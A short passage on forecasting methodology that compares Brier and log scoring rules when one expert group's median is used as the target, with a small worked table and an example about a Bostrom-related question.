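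A reciprocal ranking is therefore not a ranking under every proper rule for the event itself, because the event doesn't enter the calculation. Even if we accept the other group's median as the true probability, the choice of rule still matters. Suppose the median is 1%, and two forecasters say 0.1% and 3%. The expected cost of each error is:

| Forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
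| 3% | 0.000400 | 0.0092 |

The first forecaster does better on the Brier score and the second on the log score. If both forecasts were on the same side of 1%, the closer one would do better under every strictly proper rule, provided that 1% is the true probability.

The choice of which group's forecast to use as the target can matter more than the choice of scoring rule. On the question about Bostrom, a forecast of 2% beats one of 8% if the target is the superforecasters' 1%, but loses to it if the target is the experts' 9%. Once we have picked the target, every strictly proper rule gives the same ranking of these two forecasts.
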